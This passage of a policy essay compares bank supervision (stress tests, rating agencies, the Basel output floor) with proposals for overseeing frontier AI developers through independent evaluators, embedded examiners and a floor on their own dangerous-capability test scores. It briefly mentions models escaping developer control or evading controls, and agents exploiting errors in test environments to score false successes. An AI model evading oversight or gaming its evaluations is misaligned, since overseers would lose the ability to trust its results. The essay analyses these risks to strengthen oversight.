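| Silicon Valley Bank | Strong but little used | Good | Slow handover between teams | Strong in law | No full test due until 2024 |

OFHEO fits Barnard's claim fairly well, but even a fully independent agency would have had to follow the 1992 law. In Europe, the ECB helped write the scenarios for the 2010 and 2011 tests, so a central bank's involvement was not enough. By 2014 the tester's powers, data, staff and independence had all improved, and nobody can say which change mattered most. Barnard himself attributes the European improvement more to competence than to freedom from interference. The central bank that ran the successful 2009 test also supervised Silicon Valley Bank. It ran that test jointly with an elected government, which announced the test and promised the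 money to back it.

Independence probably helps most with choosing the scenario, because that is where a government has most reason to avoid an embarrassing assumption. But some assumptions can embarrass central banks too. The ECB, whose job is to keep inflation low and stable, left falling prices out of its 2014 scenario because it did not expect them, and euro-area inflation turned negative that December.

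### Evaluators paid by the firms they test

Before 2008, the companies that issued mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities. A few large banks created most of them, so a strict agency could lose a lot of business to a rival. The agencies also advised on how to design the securities, which let issuers tailor each one to get the rating they wanted. Wrong ratings did more damage because the law required some investors to hold only highly rated assets. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

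AI developers are now choosing their own auditors. Duball describes the September 2026 accord as a continuation of self-regulation (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Its six signatories have until 31 December to hire external safety auditors (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

An auditor with only six customers loses a large part of its market if one leaves. A developer can also refuse an evaluator access to its next model, so even an unpaid evaluator has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

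Anthropic has drafted a federal bill that addresses part of this problem. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). This would stop a developer from paying only for a pass, but the developer could still hire a more lenient evaluator the next year. The risk of losing clients in this way was the main pressure on the rating agencies. A public body could remove that pressure by assigning evaluators to developers for fixed terms and paying the evaluators from a levy on the industry.

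Reassuringly, customers and governments can still ignore an unconvincing AI audit, whereas investors had to use credit ratings by law. That will become harder as laws such as Illinois's begin to require audits. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups have asked the Senate to make audits mandatory and independent, and to have the government set the safety standards. Government standards matter as much as mandatory, independent audits, because even an honest auditor can do little with a standard that the developer wrote.

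### What an AI tester has and would need

Bank examiners can demand a bank's records. The EU's AI Office has a similar right over AI developers, but Britain's AISI still depends on their consent.

A tester needs access to the model before release, a version with its safeguards off, and the evidence the company's own safety team relied on. It also needs access to models the company uses only internally, because a model can escape its developer's control or help an insider steal secrets even if it is never sold.

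A tester would also need the power to delay a release, or quick access to someone who has it. Anthropic's draft would allow the government to block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. An evaluator that found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it.

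The amounts are reasonable, but "imminent" is a very demanding standard. Even a perfect score on AISI's Zero Energy range can't show that an attack is imminent, and a developer's lawyers would point this out. It would make more sense to require stronger evidence for longer delays. A score above a published threshold could justify holding a model back for a few weeks while the tester investigates, and a longer ban could require something closer to Anthropic's standard.

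Mark Thomas, who studied AI governance at Harvard Law School, estimates that a good AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year. At that rate, CAISI's $10 million budget would pay for ten people and leave nothing for computers. In 2014 the Fed assigned 15 to 20 staff to each of the eight largest banks. The same staffing for six AI developers would take 90 to 120 people, which would cost $90 million to $120 million a year if everyone earned $1 million. Many would earn less, but CAISI's budget would still be far too small.

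A tester's independence also depends on who funds it. The Fed funds itself, whereas OFHEO depended on an annual vote in Congress and CAISI does now. A levy on developers would be steadier, but a tester with only six contributors might hesitate to offend one of them. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) suggests instead charging the companies that supply computing power, at a rate within limits set by law. Those companies would pass the cost on to all their customers, so no single developer would have much influence over the tester's budget.

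Political independence may be the hardest of these to provide in the United States. Barnard would ideally give an AI regulator the same structure as the Fed but doubts that this is feasible, which he suggests strengthens the case for a larger military role. The armed forces have a professional staff that AI companies would find hard to lobby. But they take orders from the president, so they offer little protection from the White House. Thomas notes that the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so he proposes putting the tester partly outside the government.

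### A FINRA for AI

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that US stockbrokers must join and pay for. It writes rules for them, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. The SEC, a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and a budget of $1.3 billion, according to *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026).

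Google has proposed a similar body for AI. In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering one too, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The administration circulated a draft executive order, but the plan then stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

In Thomas's version, all frontier developers selling in the United States would have to follow the body's rules, and models would have to pass its safety evaluations even if only the developer used them. The body could pay market salaries. Directors from outside the industry would hold a majority of two or three seats on its board, and the president could not remove them. A federal supervisor would approve every rule and write its own if the body failed to. It could also punish developers directly. Thomas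 argues that members would also want the rules enforced against their rivals, since each rule costs some companies more than others.

That last argument is only partly convincing. Developers want their rivals inspected, but they all gain from a test that everyone passes. With perhaps a dozen members, they could agree on such a test quite easily. Thomas replies that a dozen firms are also easier for the public and the supervisor to watch than 3,000.

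A bigger weakness is that the board's outside directors would need the support of a majority of the industry's own directors. Thomas wants this so that the industry respects the people who judge it, but it would also let developers reject anyone they expected to be tough. The supervisor could veto candidates but could not appoint its own.

The Cato Institute raises a constitutional objection. US courts let private bodies help regulate an industry only if public officials keep the final authority. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the case. Losing a safety certificate could harm an AI developer as much as expulsion harms a securities firm, if the developer needed the certificate to release a model.

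Congress could solve the legal problem by adding government approvals and appeals, but each one would slow the body down, and speed was one of the main reasons for having it. The exchanges largely governed themselves after 1934, until Congress expanded the SEC's powers over them in 1975. Cato expects government control over an AI body to grow in the same way.

The objection is sound when applied to the power to punish or to block a release, and Thomas's design already gives a federal agency the final decision on both. It is much weaker against having private experts write and run tests. Cato itself says that only decisions with serious consequences need the slower procedure.

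Cato would go further and create several private evaluation bodies, each attached to an existing agency. One for hacking might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency and one for biology to the health department, while CAISI would set minimum standards for all of them. Specialists would probably write better tests. But Cato also wants evaluators to compete, and it concedes that developers might then shop around for the most lenient one. The mortgage issuers did that. Competition is safe only if someone other than the developer chooses the evaluator.

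### Examiners inside the companies

Another option is to copy the supervision of the largest banks, in which a permanent team of officials follows one firm all year, reads its internal reports and questions its staff. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes placing federal examiners inside the leading AI companies, with full access to models and facilities. Government agencies would first publish a scale of hazard levels and the safeguards required at each, which the examiners would then enforce. A draft bill in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe the bill in *The strongest AI bills yet* and rate it the strongest of three current bills.

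Permanent examiners suit AI better than an annual test does, because some of the worst risks arise during development. A team that knows the company is also harder to fool, because it can ask about anything that looks odd instead of waiting for a standard report. The cost is manageable while there are only a few frontier developers.

The main danger is that examiners come to adopt the company's point of view, or hope to work there. Bank supervisors try to prevent this by moving staff between firms every few years and by making them wait before taking a job with a firm they supervised. They also compare several firms on the same question, which makes a lenient team easier to spot. Giving more people access to a model also makes it easier to steal, so examiners would have to do the most sensitive work on the company's premises.

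Silicon Valley Bank's examiners found many problems but did not make the bank fix them promptly. An examiner inside an AI company would need deadlines for the company to fix problems, and consequences if it misses them. The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary block a dangerous model. Most of its other measures would take 18 months to come into force, a long time in the AI industry.

### The voluntary programme as a licence

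Under a licensing system, a developer may not release a model until somebody approves it. The June 2026 order says it creates no such requirement, but the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the United States has a licensing system in practice. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, removing them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. In July, the administration gave OpenAI the go-ahead to release it broadly.

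The left-leaning Center for American Progress strongly opposes Trump, but the argument does not come only from his opponents. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, had called the programme an involuntary approval system in June.

Just Security, a legal journal, points out that the administration could not lawfully create a permit scheme without authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly stop an attempt. This is a good argument about what the order does, but developers may still treat a request as an instruction. Export controls already have a basis in law, and a company that has watched a rival lose its main product to them has good reason to comply.

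The claim therefore seems right for that summer, though the evidence covers only two companies and a few weeks. The government lifted both restrictions after informal talks. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished in October. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether approval depended on a test result. A developer in this position has to wait for permission, which is the main burden of a licence, without knowing the standard or how to appeal. The public doesn't get the main benefit of a licence, which is a guarantee that someone has tested the model properly.

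The MONITOR Act, another of the three bills, would make approval before release a legal requirement. It would rely on independent organisations to test the models, which again raises the question of who chooses and pays them. The third bill, the FRONTIER Act, sets no binding federal safety standards, although it too would give the government power to block dangerous models. Courts might treat a model or its output as speech, and a licensing law would then need clear criteria, quick decisions and access to a judge, and the government would have to justify each refusal.

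Any such law also has to settle what happens if the tester runs out of time. If the developer may then release the model, an understaffed tester will let models through unexamined, and developers will have a reason to lobby for a small testing budget. If the developer has to wait, a staff shortage becomes an unplanned ban, and developers will want the tester to have enough people. The second rule gives the industry a better incentive, but it would also let a hostile government block releases by underfunding the tester.

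## The output floor on banks' internal models

Even a large regulator can't value every loan itself, so in Europe and many other places, large banks calculate much of their everyday capital requirement with internal models. These models can distinguish between risks that a few official weights treat as the same. The output floor lets banks keep using the models but limits how much they can reduce the requirement.

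### How the floor works

The Basel Committee agreed on the floor in December 2017. The rule in BIS's *Governors and Heads of Supervision finalise Basel III reforms* (2017) comes down to one formula:

**RWA used = the larger of (internal-model RWA) and (72.5% × standardised RWA)**

Suppose a bank has lent $100 billion to companies. Its internal model gives half of the loans a risk weight of 30% and the riskier half a weight of 90%, so its risk-weighted assets (RWA) are $15 billion + $45 billion = $60 billion. The standardised approach gives every loan a weight of 100%, so standardised RWA is $100 billion and the floor is 72.5% of that, or $72.5 billion. With a capital requirement of 10%, the floor raises the capital the bank needs from $6 billion to $7.25 billion, an increase of 21%.

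The table shows what the same bank would need if its model produced other totals.

| Internal-model RWA ($bn) | Floor ($bn) | RWA used ($bn) | Capital at 10% ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 72.5 | 90 | 9.00 |
| 75 | 72.5 | 75 | 7.50 |
| 60 | 72.5 | 72.5 | 7.25 |
| 50 | 72.5 | 72.5 | 7.25 |

*Basel III reform*, from Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, describes the same rule as a 27.5% cap on the capital that banks can save by using their own models. It reports that the floor's level was the last issue settled in 2017. In 2016, the Committee had been considering levels from 60% to 90%. The final figure is a political compromise and was not derived from an estimate of how wrong the models were.

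The floor applies to the bank's total rather than to each model, so it may not constrain one very optimistic model. Suppose a bank has two businesses, each with standardised RWA of $50 billion. Its models give $20 billion for one and $55 billion for the other. The total of $75 billion is above the floor, so the floor has no effect, even though the first model's figure is 60% below the standardised one.

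Banks must also publish their standardised RWA. This may be useful even where the floor doesn't bind, because investors can see how much of a bank's capital ratio depends on its own models.

### What changes once the floor binds

If the bank with $60 billion of internal-model RWA lowers that figure to $50 billion by further understating its risks, its capital requirement stays the same, which is the purpose of the floor. But the requirement also stays the same if the bank lowers the figure honestly, by replacing about $17 billion of its riskier loans with safe ones.

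The floor also lets the bank take more risk without holding more capital. The bank could replace $20 billion of safe loans with riskier ones that pay more interest. Its internal-model RWA would rise from $60 billion to $72 billion, which is still below the floor, so the floor would still set its capital requirement. That requirement would not change, because the standardised approach gives both kinds of loan the same weight.

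The incentive has a limit. If the bank swaps much more than $20 billion, its own model produces a figure above the floor and its capital requirement starts to rise. Supervisors may also object to the riskier lending, and it may worsen the bank's stress test results. But a bank whose modelled figure is well below the floor can take on a lot more risk before its capital requirement rises.

### The evidence that models understated risk

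A floor is easiest to justify if internal models usually err in the bank's favor. The Basel Committee's *Basel III* (2017) says that many people lost faith in banks' reported capital ratios at the height of the crisis, and that a key objective is to reduce "excessive variability" of risk-weighted assets. But variability alone doesn't establish bias, since some banks may be too cautious and others too optimistic.

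The most direct test compares banks' predictions with what borrowers later did. *The limits of model-based regulation*, by Behn, Haselmann and Vig, makes this comparison using records of individual German loans. German banks began using models for capital requirements in 2007, but supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, so for some years the same bank had some loans under the new approach and others that had not yet moved to it.

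Loans that had moved to the model-based approach had lower reported default probabilities and lower risk weights than those that had not yet moved. Yet they defaulted more often, and the banks lost more on them. Banks' regulatory estimates were too low by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that their loan officers knew about risk that the regulatory models did not reflect.

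A recession can't easily explain the gap between the two groups of loans, since both went through the same one. It could explain why defaults exceeded predictions, because a model is supposed to estimate the average over good and bad years. In a later version of the study, Behn and colleagues found more underreporting at banks that stood to gain more from it, which makes an innocent error even less likely.

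The Basel formula is sensitive to a difference of half a percentage point in the estimated probability of default. For a typical company loan, with a 45% loss on default and two and a half years to run, lowering the estimate from 1% to 0.5% cuts the risk weight from about 92% to about 70%. On a $100 million loan with an 8% requirement, this reduces the capital needed from $7.4 million to $5.6 million.

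This example also shows that the floor stops the most extreme results but may correct little of an ordinary understatement. If a bank made that error on all its company loans, and the standardised weight was 100%, the floor would raise its RWA from 70% of the loans' value to 72.5%, while the correct figure would be 92%.

Banks often share a large company loan in a syndicate, which exposes them all to the same borrower on the same terms. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, compared risk estimates within these syndicates and found that banks with less capital reported lower risk. The pattern held after they allowed for lasting differences between banks, and it was stronger for loans that were large, risky or hard for outsiders to judge.

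Honest disagreement about a borrower shouldn't depend on whether the lender is short of capital. Low-capital banks' estimates also explained the interest rates on the loans less well, so they probably contained less real information. An earlier version, *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014), put the difference in default probability at up to one percentage point across a whole portfolio.

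Not all disagreement comes from banks' incentives, though. In *Banking on Disagreement*, Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues used banks' confidential reports to the Fed on the same borrowers and loans. They link the disagreement to private information and differences between credit models, as well as to incentives. A bank that has handled a company's accounts for 20 years may have good reason to think it safer than other lenders do. Loans on which banks disagreed more because of their models, incentives or private information carried higher interest rates.

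*The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) examines banks' own reports of the risk in their trading books. Each day a bank estimates a loss that it should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred, or two or three times a year. If losses exceed the estimate much more often, the estimate was too low. The paper found that when a bank's equity capital fell, its losses exceeded its reported estimates more often in the following quarter. The effect was larger at banks with big trading operations and when the whole financial system was under stress.

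A crisis can both reduce a bank's capital and make markets more volatile, so some of these breaches could have happened without manipulation. The study tries to separate manipulation from the effects of a crisis by using a jump in the Basel penalty for breaches, and concludes that banks' incentives played a part.

That automatic penalty was too weak to remove a bank's incentive to understate its risk. Regulators multiplied the bank's risk estimate by 3 to get its capital requirement, and raised the multiplier in steps, up to 4 for ten or more breaches in a year. Suppose an honest estimate is $100 million, which gives a requirement of $300 million. If the bank reports $70 million instead, it can expect about 13 breaches a year (assuming that profits and losses follow a bell curve) and the highest multiplier. Its requirement is then 4 × 70 = $280 million, which is still $20 million lower than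 if it had reported honestly. The supervisor could, however, withdraw its approval for the model.

The Basel Committee ran a more controlled experiment by asking banks to assess identical hypothetical portfolios. In its 2013 exercise on trading risk, the capital requirement for one diversified portfolio ranged from about €13 million to €34 million across 15 banks' models. Part of that range arose because national supervisors had set different multipliers.

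When 32 large banks assessed the credit risk of the same governments, banks and companies, they mostly ranked the borrowers in the same order but disagreed about how risky they were overall. If every bank had started with a capital ratio of 10%, these differences would have moved the ratios of the most extreme banks up or down by as much as two percentage points, and those of most banks by no more than one. The Committee also found that up to three-quarters of the variation in banks' actual average risk weights came from differences in the assets they held.

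Banks' models gave inconsistent results for identical portfolios, and the German and syndicate studies show that the errors tended to favour banks with something to gain. This is a strong case for limiting how far a bank can lower its capital requirement by using its own estimates. The evidence doesn't show that manipulation caused most of the variation between banks, or that 72.5% is the right limit.

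### A leverage ratio, or no models at all

Regulators have two simpler ways to limit the models. One is a minimum leverage ratio, which compares capital with a bank's total assets and ignores risk weights. The other is to abolish internal models for capital requirements and have every bank use the standardised approach, which amounts to an output floor of 100%.

The table uses the invented bank's weights. It shows how much capital, in millions of dollars, the bank would need for each extra $100 million of an asset if the rule in that column were the binding one. The risk-based requirement is 10%, and the leverage ratio is the Basel minimum of 3%.

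| Extra $100 million of | Internal model | Output floor | Standardised approach | Leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Safe company loans | 3 | 7.25 | 10 | 3 |
| Riskier company loans | 9 | 7.25 | 10 | 3 |

The leverage ratio is the only one of the four that still works when the regulator's own risk weights are wrong. Before 2008, official weights were far too low for some highly rated mortgage securities, so a floor set at 72.5% of the resulting figure would have been even lower. A floor also adds nothing to the capital required for a government bond with a weight of zero, even if the government later defaults.

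But the leverage ratio discourages banks from holding safe assets, which is why regulators added risk weights in the first place. To reduce this effect, American regulators loosened their version for the biggest banks. The final rule, summarised in RegAlert (2025), took effect on 1 April 2026 and makes the ratio a backstop to the risk-based requirements.

Banks must meet risk-based and leverage requirements at the same time, and whichever requires more capital affects their decisions. The hypothetical bank needs only $3 billion under a 3% leverage ratio, so its output floor matters much more. For the largest banks, the 2017 agreement added a leverage buffer equal to half of their risk-based surcharge, according to Shearman & Sterling's *Basel III Finally Finalized*. A bank with a 2% surcharge would therefore need a leverage ratio of 4% rather than 3%.

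Abolishing the models is simpler than setting a floor, because no part of the requirement then depends on the bank's estimates, but it also discards the bank's knowledge of its own risks. In the example, the standardised approach treats both kinds of company loan the same, so the bank always has an incentive to make the riskier kind. With a floor, this incentive exists only while the floor binds. Bundesbank (2018) says the 2017 reforms aimed to reduce the variation in RWA and the danger from faulty models while balancing sensitivity to risk against complexity. The Committee did remove models entirely in one area, operational risk, which covers losses from fraud, lawsuits, failed computer systems and similar events.

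### The case against the floor

Banks with low-risk loans have the best reason to complain about the floor. In a country where hardly anyone defaults, a mortgage lender's model might give a typical mortgage a risk weight of 10%, while the standardised weight is 30%. A binding floor raises the effective weight to almost 22%, so the lender needs more than twice as much capital. If the model is right, the floor makes safe lending more expensive for no benefit.

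Defenders of the floor can reply that nobody knows whether the model is right. A country can go decades without a serious fall in house prices, and a model based only on those decades will rate mortgages as very safe. Banks' trading models before 2008 had the same flaw because they were based on a calm year or two. This reply is strongest where disasters are rare and the data cover a short period, but it is weak for credit cards or small loans, where a bank sees thousands of defaults every year and a supervisor can check the estimates fairly quickly.

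The floor may also discourage banks from improving their models. A bank that expects the floor to set its capital requirement whatever it does has less reason to pay for better data. But it still needs to price its loans, and can use a good model for that. The German evidence suggests that the banks' pricing was already better informed than their regulatory estimates, so weakening the link between the model and the capital requirement might even lead banks to estimate risk more honestly.

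The push towards riskier assets is harder to dismiss, because it follows directly from the formula. Regulators can reduce it by making the standardised weights distinguish more finely between risks, and the 2017 agreement did some of this. Mortgage weights, for example, now depend on the size of the loan compared with the value of the house. But finer weights also make the standardised approach more complicated, and more like a model that the regulator has written for every bank.

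The incentives are also bad without a floor, because a bank can reduce its capital requirement either by taking less risk or by reporting less risk, and reporting less is cheaper. The floor removes the reward for both once the bank's own figure is far enough below the official one. Whether this is a good trade-off depends on how many banks reach that point and how far below they are.

There are fairness arguments both for and against the floor. European banks tend to keep mortgages on their books, while American banks sell many of theirs to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, so the same floor costs some European lenders more. Many European companies also have no credit rating, and the standardised approach normally gives a loan to an unrated company a weight of 100%, however sound the company is. On the other hand, small banks everywhere use the standardised approach because they can't afford to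 build and maintain approved models. Behn and colleagues found that model-based rules benefited large banks at smaller banks' expense, and the floor reduces that advantage.

### Adoption in Europe, Britain and Canada

The 2017 agreement set a start date of 1 January 2022, with a phase-in over five years. When the pandemic began, the Committee delayed the start by a year. Few major jurisdictions met the new date.

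The EU's floor started at 50% on 1 January 2025 and rises to 72.5% in 2030. The table applies this timetable to the invented bank, which has standardised RWA of $100 billion and internal-model RWA of $60 billion.

| Year | EU floor | RWA used ($bn) | Capital at 10% ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 50% | 60 | 6.00 |
| 2026 | 55% | 60 | 6.00 |
| 2027 | 60% | 60 | 6.00 |
| 2028 | 65% | 65 | 6.50 |
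| 2029 | 70% | 70 | 7.00 |
| 2030 | 72.5% | 72.5 | 7.25 |

The floor does not raise this bank's capital requirement in the first three years. It is therefore too early to look for evidence that the European floor has made banks safer, and a finding of little effect in 2026 would mostly reflect the gradual phase-in.

The EU also made temporary exceptions to the weights used to calculate the floor. Until the end of 2032, a bank may give loans to an unrated company a weight of 65% instead of 100% if the bank's own model puts the company's probability of default at 0.5% or less. Suppose this applies to all of the invented bank's safe loans. Its standardised RWA for the floor falls from $100 billion to $82.5 billion (32.5 + 50). At 72.5% of that, the floor is $59.8 billion, just below the $60 billion from the bank's model, so it no longer binds.

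The exception has a sensible basis, because a company without a rating isn't necessarily risky. But it makes the floor depend partly on the model it is meant to limit. A bank that understates default probabilities lowers its internal-model RWA and may lower its floor too.

Britain has moved more slowly. In January 2025 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, postponed its version of the floor by a year to 1 January 2027, citing uncertainty about what the United States would do. It kept 2030 as the date for the full 72.5% floor. Canada started earlier than either, then halted its phase-in at 67.5% in 2025 because other countries were falling behind. Each country worries that its banks will lose business if it moves first, so a delay in one country gives others a reason to delay.

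### The American proposal of March 2026

The United States already has a stricter limit than the Basel floor in one respect. Moore & Van Allen's *Capital Recalibration* explains that the largest banks must calculate their capital under both the standardised approach and an internal-models approach, and use the more binding result. This works much like an output floor of 100%, although it uses an older and cruder set of standardised weights.

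In 2023 US regulators proposed replacing this arrangement with the last parts of the Basel agreement, including the 72.5% floor. They estimated that this would raise capital requirements at the affected banks by 16%. A revised plan in 2024 reduced the increase to 9% for the largest banks, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). Neither version took effect. The law firm Debevoise (2026) attributes the new attempt to the "significant backlash" against the 2023 proposals.

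That new attempt came on 19 March 2026, when the Fed, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued three proposals together. The one for the largest banks would drop the output floor. It would also end the use of internal models for credit risk and operational risk, so there would be much less modelling for a floor to limit.

Under the proposal, the largest banks would calculate a single set of requirements called the expanded risk-based approach, and other banks could opt in. The approach uses standardised methods for credit, equity and operational risk (Jones Day, *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework*, 2026). The operational risk charge would depend on the bank's volume of business (OCC, *Bulletin 2026-9*, 2026), so a bank could not reduce it by modelling its own lawsuits more favourably.

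For ordinary loans, the US proposal limits banks' ability to measure their own risk more strictly than the Basel floor does. A bank's model could reduce its required capital by up to 27.5% under the floor, but not at all under the proposal. The bank's judgement may still play a part, though. The OCC says that weights for loans to companies would reflect the borrower's assessed creditworthiness. Since 2010 US law has barred regulators from relying on credit ratings in their rules, so much of that assessment will probably fall to the bank.

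The proposal is weaker on trading. Banks could still use internal models for market risk if supervisors approve them, with no overall floor on the result. These are the models that failed worst before 2008, and the ones in which Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng found underreporting. Protection would come from supervisors' approval and a standardised method that the OCC calls "a credible fallback" for models that are not good enough. This could work well, but it relies on a supervisor noticing a problem and acting on it, whereas a floor applies automatically.

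How much capital banks need is a separate question from who measures the risk. National Mortgage News' *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board* estimates that the proposals and the changes to stress testing would together cut CET1 requirements for the largest banks by 4.8%. The regulators would take away most of the banks' power to lower their own requirements, but would also lower those requirements. Someone who thinks banks have too much capital could welcome both steps, while someone who thinks they have too little might support the first and oppose the second.

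In the Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026), the agencies say they reviewed the whole framework and tried to reduce overlaps between requirements. In a joint comment letter in June, the Bank Policy Institute, American Bankers Association, Financial Services Forum and Consumer Bankers Association (2026) argued that some overlap with the stress test remained and would make banks hold too much capital for operational risk. The complaint is reasonable in principle, because a bank shouldn't have to cover the same loss twice. But the two rules measure different things, since the operational-risk requirement is based on a bank's volume of business in any year and the stress test projects its losses in a severe recession.

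The proposal was still not final in the first week of December 2026. On 1 December Bowman told Congress that the Fed should vote on it by the end of the year, Reuters reported in *Bowman* (Schroeder, 2026). The board has since scheduled the vote for 10 December, according to *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026). The proposal also lacked a compliance date, and *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026) reported that without one, banks' risk teams would struggle to get the money and staff to prepare.

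## What a floor under AI developers' own assessments would require

The output floor for banks works because regulators can calculate a second figure for the same loans and compare it with the bank's own. An AI floor would limit how far a developer's own finding of low risk can reduce the safeguards it must apply. To set this floor, a regulator would need a test that it runs the same way on every model, a common unit for comparing its result with the developer's, and a rule that links results to safeguards.

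### A 72.5% floor on a test score

Suppose the law requires strict safeguards for any model that completes at least 25% of a set of dangerous hacking tasks. The developer tests its new model and gets a success rate of 20%. The government tests the same model with its standard elicitation and gets 40%. If the law copied the banks' percentage, the rule would be

**score used = the larger of (developer's score) and (72.5% × standard score)**

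The floor is 72.5% of 40%, or 29%. That is above the threshold, so the safeguards apply even though the developer's own test result was below it.

Now suppose the government's test had given 30%. The floor would be about 22%, so the safeguards would not apply to the model even though that test had put it above the threshold. The same would happen with any standard score from 25% to about 34%.

Banks get a discount because they may know that their loans are safer than the official weights imply. A developer rarely has a comparable reason for one, because a lower score usually reflects weaker elicitation. The sensible floor on an AI score is therefore 100%, which means that the higher score counts. The main exception is a false success. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests of AI models, warns that agents sometimes find answers online or exploit errors in the test environment.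 A developer should be able to challenge such successes one by one, but they don't justify a 27.5% discount on every score.

Percentage scores also have a ceiling of 100%, so a floor set at 72.5% of a model's score can never exceed 72.5%, and it could never trigger stricter safeguards that started at 80%. Models quickly reach the ceiling on real tests. On one of the mathematics tests that CAISI used for GLM-5.2, that model scored 98.6%, Claude Mythos Preview 99.5% and GPT-5.5 100%, though the three differ widely in other abilities.

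CAISI's common scale of ability is less affected by ceilings, but a percentage of a score on it is meaningless because the scale's zero is arbitrary. CAISI (2026) gave the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro a score of 800. A 72.5% floor would be 580, which allows a discount of 220 points. If CAISI added 1,000 points to every model's score, nothing about the models would change, but the discount would grow to 495. A floor on this scale would therefore have to limit the discount to a fixed number of points. In the invented example, 20% and 40% are about 170 points apart, so a limit of 100 points would raise the developer's 20% to 27%.

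A percentage floor is even harder to apply to safeguards, because developers' safety frameworks sort models into tiers, and 72.5% of the third tier has no meaning. Safeguards also do different jobs. Filters stop customers from misusing a model, security around the weights stops thieves, and limits on an agent's permissions reduce the damage it can do by itself. Capital can absorb losses from any kind of loan, but a better filter doesn't prevent theft, so the law would need a separate list of minimum safeguards for each danger.

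### Running the same test on every model

Developers currently test in very different ways. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes a developer that gave its model 12 attempts at hacking puzzles but often only one at tests of self-improvement. For some other models, it found no reported tests. The number of attempts matters a lot because a model that succeeds in 10% of independent attempts has a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in 12.

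A model's test score also depends on its scaffold, the software around the model. Epoch AI reports that changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on a coding test by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. A regulator could use one scaffold for every model, which makes comparison fair but may understate the abilities of models that work better in their own products. Testing each model in its developer's best product shows more of what users can get from it, but makes the results harder to compare and repeat. The second approach seems safer for a floor on dangerous abilities, because criminals will use whatever setup works.

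The computing budget is the hardest setting to standardise. AISI has tested models on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Any competent tester could apply that rule to every model, but a fixed budget understates the newest models' capabilities most. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that raising the limit to 50 million tokens lifted the leading models' estimated time horizon from about 2 hours to 14. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human time, that a model has an 80% chance of completing. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones.

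AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. AISI also found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate. In this example, each doubling would add about 5.4 percentage points, and the model would cross a 25% threshold at about 26 million tokens. A developer and a regulator using different token budgets could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model without either making a mistake.

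METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, considers a score at fixed spending unsatisfactory if it is still rising when the money runs out. The standard could instead require testers to raise the budget until the score levels off or spending reaches a published cap. AISI is working on something close to this. This need not cost much for short tasks. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average, so five attempts at each of 70 tasks would cost around $3,500 per model. Long attacks on simulated company networks would cost more, and AISI found that some models keep improving beyond 100 million tokens.

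Developers' safety frameworks already contain a weak form of the rule linking results to safeguards. Twelve companies had published such frameworks by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant System Card*, for example, puts that model in the "High" category for both hacking and biological and chemical risks, which brings extra safeguards. But Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, complained that companies often don't say what score would count as dangerous. One OpenAI model had solved 70% of a set of professional-level hacking puzzles, and the company still judged that the model lacked dangerous hacking ability. A floor would have had no effect there, because raising a score changes nothing if no score triggers a safeguard.

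### Do developers' results differ from outsiders'?

An AI floor is worthwhile only if developers' own tests tend to understate danger. The table shows some comparisons on the same model. The first two come from Stein-Perlman, the third from CAISI, and the last three from Epoch AI's study of GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions.

| Model and test | Developer's result | Outsider's result |
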